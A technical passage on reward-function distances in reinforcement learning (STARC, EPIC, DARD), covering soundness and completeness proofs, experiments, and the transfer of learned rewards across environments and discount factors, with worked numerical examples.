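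The value function V must come from the environment in question. Skalse and colleagues remark that V could be computed in a different environment, chosen to make the computation easy, but this breaks the last condition on c. In E, the reward x is equivalent to the zero reward, so its canonical version should be zero. If V is computed in environment F, where x is worth collecting, the formula instead gives −0.34 for both actions in s1.

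### The same two rewards in E and F

The calculation for R1 = x + 0.01r and R2 = x − 0.01r uses a fixed policy that chooses a and b with equal probability, and γ = 0.9 as before.

In E, every action leads to s1. Under R1, action a earns 0.01 there and b earns −0.01, so the random policy's expected return is zero from both states, and the canonical values equal the rewards. In F, the random policy's return under R1 is 3.41 from s1 and 3.07 from s2. Taking a in s1 leads to s2 and has the canonical value 1 − 3.41 + 0.9 × 3.07 = 0.35. Taking b keeps the agent in s1 and has the canonical value −0.01 − 3.41 + 0.9 × 3.41 = −0.35.

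| State and action | R1 in E | R2 in E | R1 in F | R2 in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, a | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.351 | 0.338 |
| s1, b | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.351 | −0.338 |
| s2, a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s2, b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each value applies to both possible next states, so a canonical reward has eight entries, four of them nonzero. Dividing by the L2 length turns those four into 0.5 or −0.5. In F, the two standardised rewards are identical, so their distance is 0. In E, they are exact opposites, so the four nonzero entries each differ by 1 and the L2 distance is 2, the largest possible. EPIC gives 0.018 in both environments.

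Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, halves the L2 distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, which makes the value in E equal to 1. Other canonicalisations give the same result, because R1 and R2 add up to 2x, which canonicalises to zero in E, so by linearity c(R2) is always −c(R1).

### Two requirements for a good distance

As defined earlier, a distance d is sound in an environment if there is a constant U such that relative regret is at most U · d(R1, R2), for all rewards and all policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1). Skalse and colleagues call d complete if there is a constant L > 0 such that, for all R1 and R2, some pair of policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1) satisfies

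J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≥ L · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2).

A complete distance must also be zero between two rewards that each give every policy the same return. Without this clause, the definition would not limit the distance between x and the zero reward in E, because both sides of the inequality are zero for that pair.

A small distance guarantees a small relative regret if the distance is sound. Completeness means that when the distance is large, some change of policy greatly lowers return under R1 without lowering it under R2. Neither property implies the other. For example, a distance that equals 1 between any two different rewards is sound but not complete, and one that is always 0 satisfies only completeness.

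EPIC has neither property. It gives a positive distance to the earlier pair of reward functions that swap the values 1 and 0.5 between two outcomes of one action, although both rank policies identically in every environment. Skalse and colleagues show that DARD isn't complete either, using two reward functions that differ only on impossible moves. They prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete.

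### Why a small distance limits relative regret

The proof of soundness applies the bound for raw differences to the standardised rewards. There are finitely many transitions, so any two norms on rewards differ by at most a constant factor, and an admissible metric differs from a norm by at most another constant factor. So there is a constant K such that, if s(R1) and s(R2) are a distance d apart, they differ by at most Kd on any transition.

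Standardising a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies, so if J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1), π2 also does at least as well as π1 under s(R2). The bound for raw differences then limits the regret under s(R1) to 2Kd/(1 − γ).

The proof returns to R1 by multiplying by n(c(R1)), the length that the standardisation divided out, as in EPIC's proof. The first version of this step wrongly assumed that every nonzero reward has a nonzero canonical version, but a nonzero reward that consists only of shaping has a canonical version of zero. Skalse corrected the lemma, and the theorem still holds.

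EPIC's proof can't go further, because the length of its canonical rewards has no fixed relation to the range of returns. A STARC canonicalisation provides such a relation, because the range, max J − min J, is a norm on the canonical rewards. The range is never negative, scales with the reward, obeys the triangle inequality, and, among canonical rewards, is zero only for the zero reward. The last property holds because if every policy has the same return under R, then R ranks policies as the zero reward does, and the theorem of Skalse and Abate implies that the two differ only by shaping and redistribution. They therefore have the same canonical version, which is zero.

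Since the range is a norm, there is a constant K′ such that n(c(R1)) is at most K′ times the range. Combining the bounds gives soundness with U = 2KK′/(1 − γ).

In E, with L2 norms and the random policy, K can be 1 and K′ is 2, so this method gives U = 40. The guarantee is then informative only for distances below 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 2.

### The angle between two rewards

A STARC distance can be pictured using the angle between two rewards' directions on the polytope of occupancy measures. In E, a policy's return depends on only two numbers, the discounted number of times it takes a in s1 (between 0 and 9.5) and in s2 (between 0 and 0.5). The polytope is a rectangle 19 times as long as it is wide. Each reward makes return a linear function on this rectangle, with a direction in which return rises fastest. Policies with equal return lie on lines at right angles to that direction. Return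 under R1 rises towards taking a more often in s1, and return under R2 rises in the opposite direction, so the angle between them is 180 degrees. In F, the polytope has a different shape and the angle is 0.

The polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, or 96 for an environment with 32 states and 4 actions. Rewards perpendicular to it give every policy the same return, and a canonicalisation removes exactly this perpendicular part. One natural canonicalisation projects each reward orthogonally onto the directions in which the polytope extends. Skalse and colleagues prove that, among all rewards reachable by shaping and redistribution, one has the smallest L2 norm, and this projection gives that reward. VAL generally produces a different representative, which amounts to a slanted projection.

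When the angle between two rewards is small, their contour lines are almost parallel, and a move that increases R2 can reduce R1 only slightly. If the polytope were a disc, the worst-case relative regret would be sin θ for angles θ up to 90 degrees (0.17 at 10 degrees, for example) and 1 for larger angles.

The polytope contains a small ball of some diameter ε. The completeness proof takes a slice through the centre of this ball, along the two directions in which J1 and J2 rise fastest. It then picks two policies at opposite ends of the resulting disc that lie on the same contour line of J2, so someone looking only at R2 would accept a move in either direction between them. Under R1, their returns differ by ε times the steepness of J1 times sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions of fastest increase. The rest of the proof shows that θ is at least some constant times the STARC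 distance (a slanted projection can shrink angles, but only by a limited factor) and that the steepness is at least some constant times the range of returns. The product of these constants gives L.

Both published versions of this proof have a gap at large angles. Beyond 90 degrees, sin θ decreases, reaching zero when R2 = −R1. The two chosen policies then have the same return under both rewards, so there is no regret between them. Choosing two policies along the direction in which J1 rises fastest closes the gap. At an angle of 90 degrees or more, moving down the slope of J1 never lowers J2, and the loss in J1 is ε times the full steepness.

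A related theorem in the thesis shows why a graded distance is necessary here. Skalse calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. He proves that two rewards are unhackable only if they order policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same return, even though the definition allows one reward to be indifferent where the other has a preference. If the contour lines of the two returns cross at any angle, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other.

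### How much the constants can hide

Suppose two distances d1 and d2 are both sound and complete in the same environment. Completeness of d1 puts the worst-case relative regret at L1 · d1 or more, and soundness of d2 puts it at U2 · d2 or less. Hence d1 ≤ (U2/L1) · d2, and the same argument with the roles exchanged bounds d2 by a multiple of d1. (If R1 gives every policy the same return, one can use symmetry to swap the two rewards, and if both do, both distances are zero.)

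All distances with the two properties therefore agree up to constant factors. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues describe STARC as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between rewards, and they don't expect substantial improvements on it.

This argument's weakness is its constant factors, which depend on the environment and can be enormous. Suppose the true reward in E gives 1 for taking a in s2, −1 for taking b in s2, and nothing in s1. The learned reward is the same, except that it also gives 0.0002 for a and −0.0002 for b in s1. The STARC distance between the two rewards, with L2 norms, is 0.0002 wherever the agent starts. But the relative regret depends on the starting distribution, because that determines how often the agent is in s2.

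| Probability of starting in s2 | STARC distance (L2) | Worst-case relative regret | U must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0038 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 1 | 5,000 |

In the second row, the agent is hardly ever in s2, where the choice of action matters. A policy that takes b in s2 and a in s1 has a higher return under the learned reward than one that takes a in s2 and b in s1, because the agent collects the tiny bonus for a in s1 at almost every step. Under the true reward, the first policy is the worst possible and the second is optimal. The policy that is optimal under the learned reward takes a in both states and is also optimal under the true reward, so only the wider definition of regret reveals the problem. The polytope is now a rectangle nearly 10,000 times as long as it is wide, and L2 norms don't account for its shape.

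The range of returns does take account of it, and it can serve as both the norm n and the metric m. Skalse and colleagues prove that it is a norm on canonical rewards but don't work out what follows from using it twice. For any λ ≥ 0 and any two policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1),

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ [J1(π1) − λJ2(π1)] − [J1(π2) − λJ2(π2)].

The right-hand side is a difference between two returns under the reward R1 − λR2, so it can't exceed the range of returns under that reward. The regret is therefore at most the smallest such range over all λ ≥ 0. The duality theorem of linear programming implies that some pair of policies reaches this bound, so the bound equals the worst-case regret.

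Relative regret is at most d, as can be seen by setting λ to the range of J1 divided by the range of J2. The worst case is at least d/2 by the triangle inequality, so this version of the distance has U = 1 and L = ½ in every environment. For the pair in the second row of the table, this version is 1.33, more than 6,000 times the L2 version, although both are sound and complete there.

Computing the range of returns under a reward requires finding the best and worst policies. In a small, known environment, a linear program can do this, but it can also compute the worst-case regret directly, so no distance is needed to bound it. In a large environment, finding those policies takes the training runs that a reward distance was supposed to replace. The norms that take little compute to estimate involve constants that nobody knows in practice, so experiments are needed to determine whether they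 track regret well.

### Random environments

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 candidate distances, one of which was the regret itself. The other 222 combined six options for canonicalising a reward, one of which was to leave it unchanged, with various norms for the second and third steps. Some norms weighted each transition by its probability under τ.

The experiment used 192 generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. Each action had about five likely next states from any given state. Each environment had 16 pairs of random rewards. Sixteen equal steps led from the first reward of each pair to the second, and the first was compared with the reward at every step, for 49,152 comparisons in total. The intermediate steps were necessary because two random rewards with thousands of entries are almost always close to perpendicular, which would have left no similar pairs to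 test.

For each comparison, they computed the relative regret between the two optimal policies twice, treating each reward in turn as the true one, and averaged the results. They then calculated how strongly each distance correlated with this average.

| Canonicalisation | L2 for both steps | L1 for both steps | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
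| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| Smallest reward reachable by shaping | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |

STARC did best in the like-for-like comparison with L2 norms, accounting for about 73 per cent of the variance in regret, compared with about 61 per cent for EPIC. With the same norms in both steps, VAL beat the EPIC canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations.

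The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance that isn't a STARC distance. It removes shaping with the value function but doesn't remove redistribution, and it measures the final distance with a norm weighted by τ. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the weighting has much the same effect as removing redistribution, because it gives impossible transitions no weight and reduces the influence of unlikely ones. Weighted norms helped EPIC's canonicalisation less, raising its best score from 0.814 to 0.830, which closes about a quarter of the gap to STARC's best. Using the transition function only in the norm therefore didn't make up for a canonicalisation that ignores it.

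The choice of norm mattered within the STARC family too. The correlations of its 36 combinations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, although they are all equivalent in theory. Leaving out the division by a norm reduced VAL's correlation to 0.171 at best.

The experiment doesn't test the theorems directly, because it covers only optimal policies, while the theorems apply to every pair of policies that R2 ranks in the wrong order. The comparisons also aren't independent. Distance and regret both tend to grow along each series of 16 steps, so almost any reasonable measure will show a positive correlation. Even the L2 distance between rewards that were only rescaled had a correlation of 0.618. Unstructured random rewards may also behave differently from learned ones, whose errors tend to be systematic.

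### The Reacher estimate

In a continuous environment, one can only estimate the distance. Skalse and colleagues estimated it in Reacher, the simulated robot arm, using VAL with a random policy and L2 norms. They trained a neural network to predict the values and compared the standard Reacher reward with four variants.

| Variant of the standard reward | Expected relation | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
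| With random shaping | Equivalent | 0.8968 |
| With a second, less important target | Similar | 1.2570 |
| Random linear function | Unrelated | 1.3778 |
| Negative | Opposite | 1.706 |

The estimates rank the rewards correctly but are far from the true distances. The shaped reward's true distance from the standard reward is 0, but its estimated distance is nearly half the maximum of 2. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise. The estimate sums absolute differences, so errors can't cancel, and two rewards that should match exactly always appear some distance apart.

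That explains the first row but not the last, where the true distance is 2 and the estimate is too low. The angle between the canonical rewards can explain both errors. Each reward requires its own value estimates, and errors in those estimates add a component to its canonical reward that is unrelated to the other reward. This moves the angle towards 90 degrees, which corresponds to a distance of 1.41. On this interpretation, the estimate for the shaped reward implies a cosine of 0.60 instead of 1, and the estimate for the negative reward implies a cosine of −0.46 instead of −1.

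Skalse and colleagues don't regard the error as a fundamental problem for ranking candidate rewards, but it is one for a regret bound. An estimate of 0.9 for a perfectly good reward would make any bound proportional to the distance useless. The compression towards 1.41 also makes a reversed reward look less bad than it is, and it leaves little room for rewards in between. The estimate for the reward with a second target is much closer to a random function's than to the equivalent reward's. Better value estimates should reduce the error, but the experiment doesn't show how much training that would take.

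### Where the theorems stop

All the theorems assume finitely many states and actions. The VAL formula can still be applied in continuous environments, but the proofs rely at several points on the fact that any two norms differ by at most a constant factor, which is false in infinitely many dimensions. The proofs therefore don't guarantee that a finite U exists for Reacher.

Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that their notion of regret is strict. It covers every change of policy that does not lower return under R2, including changes between policies that no training run would produce, as in the example with the rare start in s2. A weaker criterion could lead to more permissive distances. The claim that STARC is unique up to constant factors holds only for distances that bound this strict form of regret from above and below. Skalse and colleagues describe their experiments as indicative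 and leave open which member of the family works best in practice.

The theory covers a single agent that sees the full state of its environment. The thesis lists these open extensions: partial observation, dynamics that depend on more than the current state and action, and environments that predict the agent's actions. Skalse and colleagues were most interested in settings with several agents. If other agents respond to what the learner does, the learner's transition function changes with its policy, so two rewards can no longer be compared on one fixed polytope.

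## What carries over when the environment changes

A STARC distance compares two rewards in one environment, but people often learn a reward in one environment and use it in another. For example, a robot may learn from demonstrations in a laboratory and then work in a kitchen with a different floor. In the kitchen, rewards that were far apart in the laboratory may be interchangeable, and rewards that were interchangeable may rank policies in opposite orders.

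### No lower bound holds everywhere

Gleave and colleagues argue against a lower bound on regret for all environments by using an environment where actions don't affect the next state. Regret there is guaranteed to be zero only if the rewards don't depend on the action either, and some pairs of reward functions cause regret in every environment. For example, if R1 gives 1 for action a and 0 for action b, and R2 = −R1, an agent that optimises R2 always chooses b and gets the lowest possible return under R1, whatever the transition function.

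Still, one counterexample is enough to refute a universal lower bound on regret. With two states and uniform distributions, a reward of 1 for arriving in s1 and a reward of 1 for arriving in s2 have an EPIC distance of 1, the maximum. But if the agent's actions don't affect which state it reaches, optimising the wrong reward causes no regret.

The triangle inequality leads to a stronger conclusion, which Gleave and colleagues don't draw. If a single distance d bounds regret from below in every environment, then d is zero between any two rewards. To see this, take any rewards R1 and R2, and let X equal R1 on every transition into s1 and R2 on all other transitions. In an environment where every action leads to s1, X and R1 give every policy the same return, so there is no regret between them and d(R1, X) = 0. In an environment where every action leads to s2, the same is true of X and R2, so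 d(X, R2) = 0. By the triangle inequality, d(R1, R2) = 0.

The only pseudometric that bounds regret from below in every environment is therefore the one that is zero for all pairs. It is zero even for the opposed rewards on a and b, which cause the largest possible loss in every environment. Letting the constant in the bound vary between environments doesn't help, because a positive distance violates the bound wherever regret is zero, whatever the positive constant. A measure that doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality can do slightly better. For example, the smallest worst-case relative regret over all environments is 1 for the opposed pair, but zero for every pair that causes no regret in at least one environment.

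### A positive distance between rewards that always agree

A weaker requirement for a distance that covers all environments would be that it is zero for exactly those pairs of rewards that order policies the same way in every environment. EPIC fails this requirement too, as Skalse and colleagues prove using the pair of rewards that differ by a swap of two values between the outcomes of one action.

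The published proof uses ε where the earlier example used 0.5. R1 gives 1 if a keeps the agent in s1 and ε if it leads to s2, while R2 gives ε if a keeps the agent in s1 and 1 if it leads to s2. The proof doesn't restrict ε, but the orderings are sure to match only if ε is positive. For example, if ε = 0 and a always keeps the agent in s1, R1 rewards a but R2 gives no reward for any action.

The EPIC distance between the two rewards is greater than zero for every positive ε except 1. It would be zero only if R2 were a scaled and shaped version of R1, equal to c · R1 + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Both rewards are zero for action b, so this would require γΦ(s′) = Φ(s) for every pair of states. Taking s′ = s gives Φ = 0. Then R2 = c · R1, which requires c = ε and cε = 1. For positive ε, both equations hold only if ε = 1, when the two rewards are identical.

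With two states, two actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.9, the EPIC distance is 0.36 for ε = 0.5 and approaches 0.77 as ε goes to zero. The rewards R1 = x + 0.01r and R2 = x − 0.01r are only 0.018 apart, yet they cause a relative regret of 1 in environment E. A large EPIC distance is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward will fail in a new environment.

### Agreement that ends with the old environment

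The swapped pair agrees everywhere because only one action ever gives reward, so the agent has no other reward to compare it with. Adding a second source of reward can make the pair disagree.

Suppose there are two states, s1 and s2, and rewards don't depend on the current state. For action a, the true reward R1 is 1 if the next state is s1 and 0 if it is s2, while the learned reward R2 is 0.5 in either case. For action b, both rewards are always 0.6. In the training environment, each action is equally likely to lead to either state.

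In that environment, a gives an average reward of 0.5 per step under both R1 and R2, and b gives 0.6. Always choosing b is therefore optimal, with a return of 6 when γ = 0.9. Every policy has the same return under R1 as under R2, so the STARC distance is zero. A demonstrator whose choices depend on expected returns behaves the same way whichever reward is the true one, so observing it for longer doesn't help identify the true reward.

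In the deployment environment, action a always leads to s1. Under R1, always choosing a now returns 10, always choosing b still returns 6, and every other policy falls in between. An agent that optimises R2 still chooses b. Its regret is 4, the whole range of returns, so its relative regret is 1.

EPIC compares rewards on individual transitions instead of averaging over next states, so it detects the disagreement. With uniform distributions the distance is 0.66, close to the 0.71 of two unrelated rewards. Recomputing the STARC distance with the new transition function would also reveal the problem, because the two rewards are then exact opposites. Skalse and colleagues recommend this, so they don't regard the dependence on the transition function as a meaningful limitation. If engineers can list the environments they expect, they can compute the distance in each and use the largest, which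 gives an upper bound on relative regret in all of them. But this requires a simulator or samples for each environment, and the laboratory's distance of zero can't reveal a problem in an environment that isn't on the list.

### How much a small change can cost

If the transition function changes only slightly, the regret measured in units of return is bounded, and the bound has a short derivation.

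Let D = R1 − R2, and suppose that, as in the example, D averages to zero under the old transition function τ for every state and action. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between τ and the new transition function τ′ for any state and action, so that at most a share δ of the probability moves between next states. Let w be the most that D varies with the next state for any single state and action. The change in transition probabilities can then shift the average of D by at most δw, so the average under τ′ lies between −δw and δw.

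A policy's return depends on a reward only through its averages over next states. In the new environment, R1 and R2 therefore act like two rewards that differ by at most δw, and the bound for raw differences gives

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ 2δw/(1 − γ)

for any two policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1) in the new environment.

The argument extends to every pair of rewards that order policies the same way in the old environment. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that rescaling and shaping R2 can make the remaining difference average to zero, and neither operation changes how R2 orders policies in any environment. If the rewards agreed only approximately in the old environment, so that the averages are within e of zero, the bound becomes 2(e + δw)/(1 − γ).

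In the example, D is 0.5 or −0.5 for a and 0 for b, so w is 1. The table shows what happens as the probability that a leads to s1 rises from one half.

| Probability that a leads to s1 | δ | Regret of optimising R2 | Relative regret | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.59 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

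Regret grows steadily once the probability passes 0.6, where a becomes better than b. Relative regret jumps from 0 to 1 there, so no bound proportional to δ can hold for it.

Skalse proves that if demonstrations come from one transition function, then some rewards that fit them equally well are as far apart as the STARC distance allows, or arbitrarily close to that, under any other transition function. This is true however similar the two transition functions are, even if they differ in only one state. The theorem holds whatever the demonstrator's reward is, and it covers optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators as well as any other model of behaviour that S′-redistribution doesn't affect.

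This is consistent with the bound because the theorem places no limit on how large the rewards can be. In the example, suppose R1 pays 10.5 for a when the next state is s1 and −9.5 when it is s2. With even odds, the average is still 0.5, and R2 still fits the behaviour perfectly. If the probability of reaching s1 rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the average under R1 becomes 0.7 and a is the better action. An agent that optimises R2 then has a regret and a relative regret of 1. The bound allows this because w is now 20, which makes 2δw/(1 − γ) equal to 4. With larger rewards that still average 0.5, an even smaller change in probability would have the same effect.

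How reassuring the bound is therefore depends on what engineers know about the true reward. If they can argue that landing in one state instead of another changes the reward by at most a known amount, small changes to the dynamics cause only small absolute losses in reward. Demonstrations in the old environment can't establish that limit because they show only the averages.

The discount factor causes the same difficulty. A reward of γ1Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is pure shaping for an agent that discounts with γ1. For an agent that discounts with γ2, it equals ordinary shaping plus (γ1 − γ2)Φ(s′), a bonus or penalty for arriving in particular states. If γ1 is 0.9, γ2 is 0.95 and one state has a potential of 100, the learned reward includes an unintended penalty of 5 each time the agent arrives in that state. Skalse proves that the STARC distance can again come arbitrarily close to its maximum after any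 change of discount, unless the agent's actions never affect the next state. This is a practical problem because researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to work out afterwards which discount produced a given behaviour.

Learning can go wrong even if the agent never leaves the training environment, because the learning algorithm needs a model of that environment. According to another of Skalse's theorems, if this model is even slightly wrong, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be within a STARC distance of 0.5 of the true one. STARC distances range from 0 to 1, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two canonical rewards.

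### When the change is large

When the environment changes a lot, a regret guarantee requires comparing the rewards transition by transition. If R1 and R2 differ only slightly on every transition, the bound for raw differences holds in any new environment. In the example, they differ by at most 0.5, so regret is at most 10.

An average difference can be enough to bound regret in a new environment if the coverage distribution includes the transitions that occur there. If c is the average size of R1 − R2 under that distribution, regret in the new environment is at most 2Kc/(1 − γ), where the coverage constant K has to hold for the policies' behavior in that environment. For example, if the comparison uses random actions in the training environment, all eight transitions are equally likely and c is 0.25. At deployment, a policy that starts in s1 and always chooses a makes the same transition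 at every step, so K is 8 and the bound is 40.

A bound of 40 is uninformative when the agent can lose at most 4. The condition still gives two things to check before using a reward in a new environment. The data should contain transitions like those in the new environment, and the comparison must not average over next states, because the error in this example lies in how R2 divides the reward between them.

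### Rewards that ignore the next state

One apparent solution is to allow only rewards that depend on the state and the action. For a given state and action, such a reward has the same value for every next state, so a learned reward can't divide an average wrongly between them. Many papers on inverse reinforcement learning assume rewards of this form.

A reward change that depends only on the state and action can preserve the policy ordering in one environment but not in another. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state, but its average under τ, γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s), depends only on the state and action. Adding this average to a reward leaves the policy ordering unchanged under τ. Under a different transition function, the added term is generally no longer shaping, because its expectation was taken under τ.

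For example, suppose that in training, action a always leads to state s1 and action b always leads to state s2. The true reward R1 is 1 for a and 0 for b. The learned reward R2 adds to R1 the average shaping from a potential that is 0 at s1 and 10 at s2, with γ = 0.9.

| State and action | Next state in training | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, a | s1 | 1 | 1 |
| s1, b | s2 | 0 | 9 |
| s2, a | s1 | 1 | −9 |
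| s2, b | s2 | 0 | −1 |

In training, R1 and R2 rank all policies identically. R2 gives a reward of 9 for taking b in s1, but the agent then moves to s2, where every action earns less under R2 than under R1. The lower rewards from s2 onward offset the higher reward for b. Starting in s1, choosing b once and a from then on returns 9 under both reward functions, compared with 10 for always choosing a.

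Now suppose both actions lead to s1. An agent that optimises R2 takes b at every step and collects 9 each time, because it never reaches the state where it would lose what it gained. Its return is 90 under R2 but 0 under R1, where the maximum is 10, so the relative regret is 1.

Restricting rewards to depend on the state alone would rule out this particular failure. The average shaping in training differs between a and b unless the potential is the same in both states, so any shaping other than a constant would make the reward depend on the action. But the restriction helps only if the true reward depends on the state alone. R1 doesn't, and neither does a reward that penalises energy use or rough handling.

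### Learning one reward from several environments

Demonstrations from a second environment can remove the ambiguity, because average shaping in one environment usually isn't average shaping in another. Skalse credits Cao and colleagues (2021) with showing that combining environments makes the reward less ambiguous when the demonstrator's reward depends on state and action.

The condition for removing it completely is a set of linear equations. Suppose an expert with one fixed reward demonstrates the task in two environments, and its choices reveal that reward up to average shaping in each. A candidate reward that fits both sets of demonstrations may still be wrong, but its error must be average shaping in both environments at once. There must then be potentials Φ and Ψ such that, for every state s and action a,

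Φ(s) − γE1[Φ(S′)] = Ψ(s) − γE2[Ψ(S′)],

where E1 and E2 average over next states in the two environments. Setting both potentials to the same constant always solves the equations, but that only adds a constant to the reward. If there are no other solutions, the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant, and it carries over to every transition function. There are |S||A| equations for 2|S| unknowns, so this requires a system of rank 2|S| − 1.

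The two environments in the last example pass the test. In the training environment, a and b lead to different states, and in the new one they lead to the same state. Subtracting the equation for b from the equation for a gives Φ(s1) = Φ(s2). The remaining equations then imply that Ψ equals the same constant. Demonstrations in both environments would therefore have revealed the extra terms in R2.

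A second environment that hardly differs from the first is less useful. If the two differ at only k combinations of state and action, the equations are solved by setting Ψ equal to Φ for any potential Φ that has the same average next-state value in both environments at those k combinations. These are k conditions on |S| numbers, so at least |S| − k independent solutions remain, and only one of them can be the harmless constant. With 32 states, the environments must differ at 31 or more combinations to leave only the constant, and moving one obstacle may change fewer than that.

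Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend such guarantees to learning from recorded demonstrations. They credit Rolland and colleagues (2022) with a rank condition for two experts, but that work assumed full access to the experts' policies, which is unavailable in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a reward learned from two experts transfers to any transition function if the experts' own transition functions differ enough. They also give a condition under which one expert is enough for local changes to the transition function. Their algorithm is probably approximately correct, meaning that with enough demonstrations it reaches a chosen accuracy with a chosen probability.

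These results are consistent with Skalse's theorem, because the theorem concerns demonstrations from one environment and rewards that may depend on the next state. When rewards depend on the next state, two environments are often too few, since each reveals at most one average reward for each state and action. If an action can lead to five states, four environments give at most four averages of five unknown numbers. Some nonzero combination of rewards still averages to zero in all four, so at least five environments with suitably different probabilities are needed. In the earlier example, a can lead to only two states, so one more environment is enough. If a led to s1 three times in four, it would be worth 0.75 under R1 and 0.5 under R2, and a demonstrator would prefer a to b only under R1.

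### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Demonstrations require skilled labour, while changing the friction of an object or the road surface in a driving simulator can be easy. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose the environment for each new batch of demonstrations from a fixed list. They report that in earlier experiments by Buening and colleagues, adaptively designed environments produced more transferable rewards than randomly chosen ones, but that the earlier work included no proof of this advantage.

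The method of Villin and colleagues is based on how strongly each possible change in the reward would affect the expert's behaviour in an environment. A few demonstrations determine the parts of the reward that affect behaviour strongly, but no number of demonstrations from that environment will determine the parts that don't affect it at all, such as average shaping or the rewards of unreachable states. The learner first cycles through the whole list of environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then always picks the environment whose demonstrations should add the most information about poorly known parts of the reward.

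The same quantity limits the loss from transfer. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in an environment is at most the information still to be gained there, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every environment. Transferring the learned reward is risky in environments where behaviour depends on parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain, and the learner visits those environments next.

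After n rounds, the worst loss over the list shrinks roughly as 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, at a rate that doesn't depend on the list's length. Estimation errors usually shrink only as 1/√n. The loss shrinks faster here because the return includes a bonus for randomness, which makes the optimal policy change smoothly with the reward. Near the optimum, a small error in the reward then causes a loss proportional to the square of the error, whereas the bound for raw differences grows in direct proportion to the error. The guarantee applies only to policies that are optimal for the learned reward, and to their return with the bonus included.

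In experiments, Villin and colleagues' method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward, and its rewards generalised best to environments outside the list. The proof's bound on the length of the first phase grows with the number of environments on the list, and the amount of information that phase must collect grows with the fourth power of the length of a demonstration. Villin and colleagues call this bound conservative and report good results after a much shorter first phase.

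The theory also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are. If the expert doesn't behave as assumed, the results still hold, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

For environments outside the list, the loss shrinks at the same rate, but further demonstrations can't reduce it below a fixed level. The remaining loss comes from parts of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of those on the list. For example, a laboratory that varies the friction and mass of objects in every possible way may still learn nothing about how the expert would act if an object could break.

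## Guarantees for policies that stay close to the data

When the data leave part of a reward uncertain, engineers can restrict the policy instead of improving the reward. They accept a reward that is accurate only on average over the transitions of a reference policy, such as an expert or an earlier version of the system, and limit how much the new policy can differ from the reference policy.

### Average error and the chi-squared divergence

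Let p(x) be the share of the reference policy's discounted visits that go to transition x, and q(x) the same share for the new policy. The chi-squared divergence between the two distributions is

χ² = Σ (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x) = Σ q(x)²/p(x) − 1.

It is 0 if both policies make every transition equally often, and infinite if the new policy makes a transition that the reference never makes.

Let e(x) = R1(x) − R2(x) be the reward error, and let ε be its root mean square over the reference's transitions. The new policy's average absolute error is the sum of q|e|. Write each term as the product of q/√p and √p|e|. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

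Σ q|e| ≤ √(Σ q²/p) · √(Σ p e²) = √(1 + χ²) · ε.

With ε = 0.1 and χ² = 3, the new policy's average error is at most 0.2, and it can equal 0.2. Suppose some transitions make up a quarter of the reference's visits, and the new policy makes only those, each four times as often as the reference does. Then χ² is 3. If R2 is wrong by 0.2 on those transitions and correct elsewhere, ε is 0.1 and the new policy's average error is exactly 0.2.

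The step to regret is the same as for the maximum difference. If π1 and π2 both stay within a limit C on χ², and J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1), then

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ 2ε√(1 + C)/(1 − γ).

In the example, the bound is 0.4/(1 − γ), or 4 when γ = 0.9. A constant error cancels when the two policies are compared, so the argument also works with q − p in place of q. This replaces √(1 + C) with √C and lowers the bound to about 3.5.

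If the new policy makes no transition more than K times as often as the reference, 1 + χ² is at most K, so a small coverage constant K guarantees a small χ². A small χ² does not guarantee a small K, so a bound based on χ² can also cover policies that make some rare transitions far more often than the reference does. This is useful because R2 may be very wrong on those transitions. If R2 is correct elsewhere, it can be wrong by 100 on a transition that accounts for one in a million of the reference's visits without raising ε above 0.1. A policy with χ² ≤ 3 can make that transition in at most about 0.17 per cent of its visits. But a sample of the reference's transitions will probably miss such an error, so ε is as hard to estimate as the EPIC distance.

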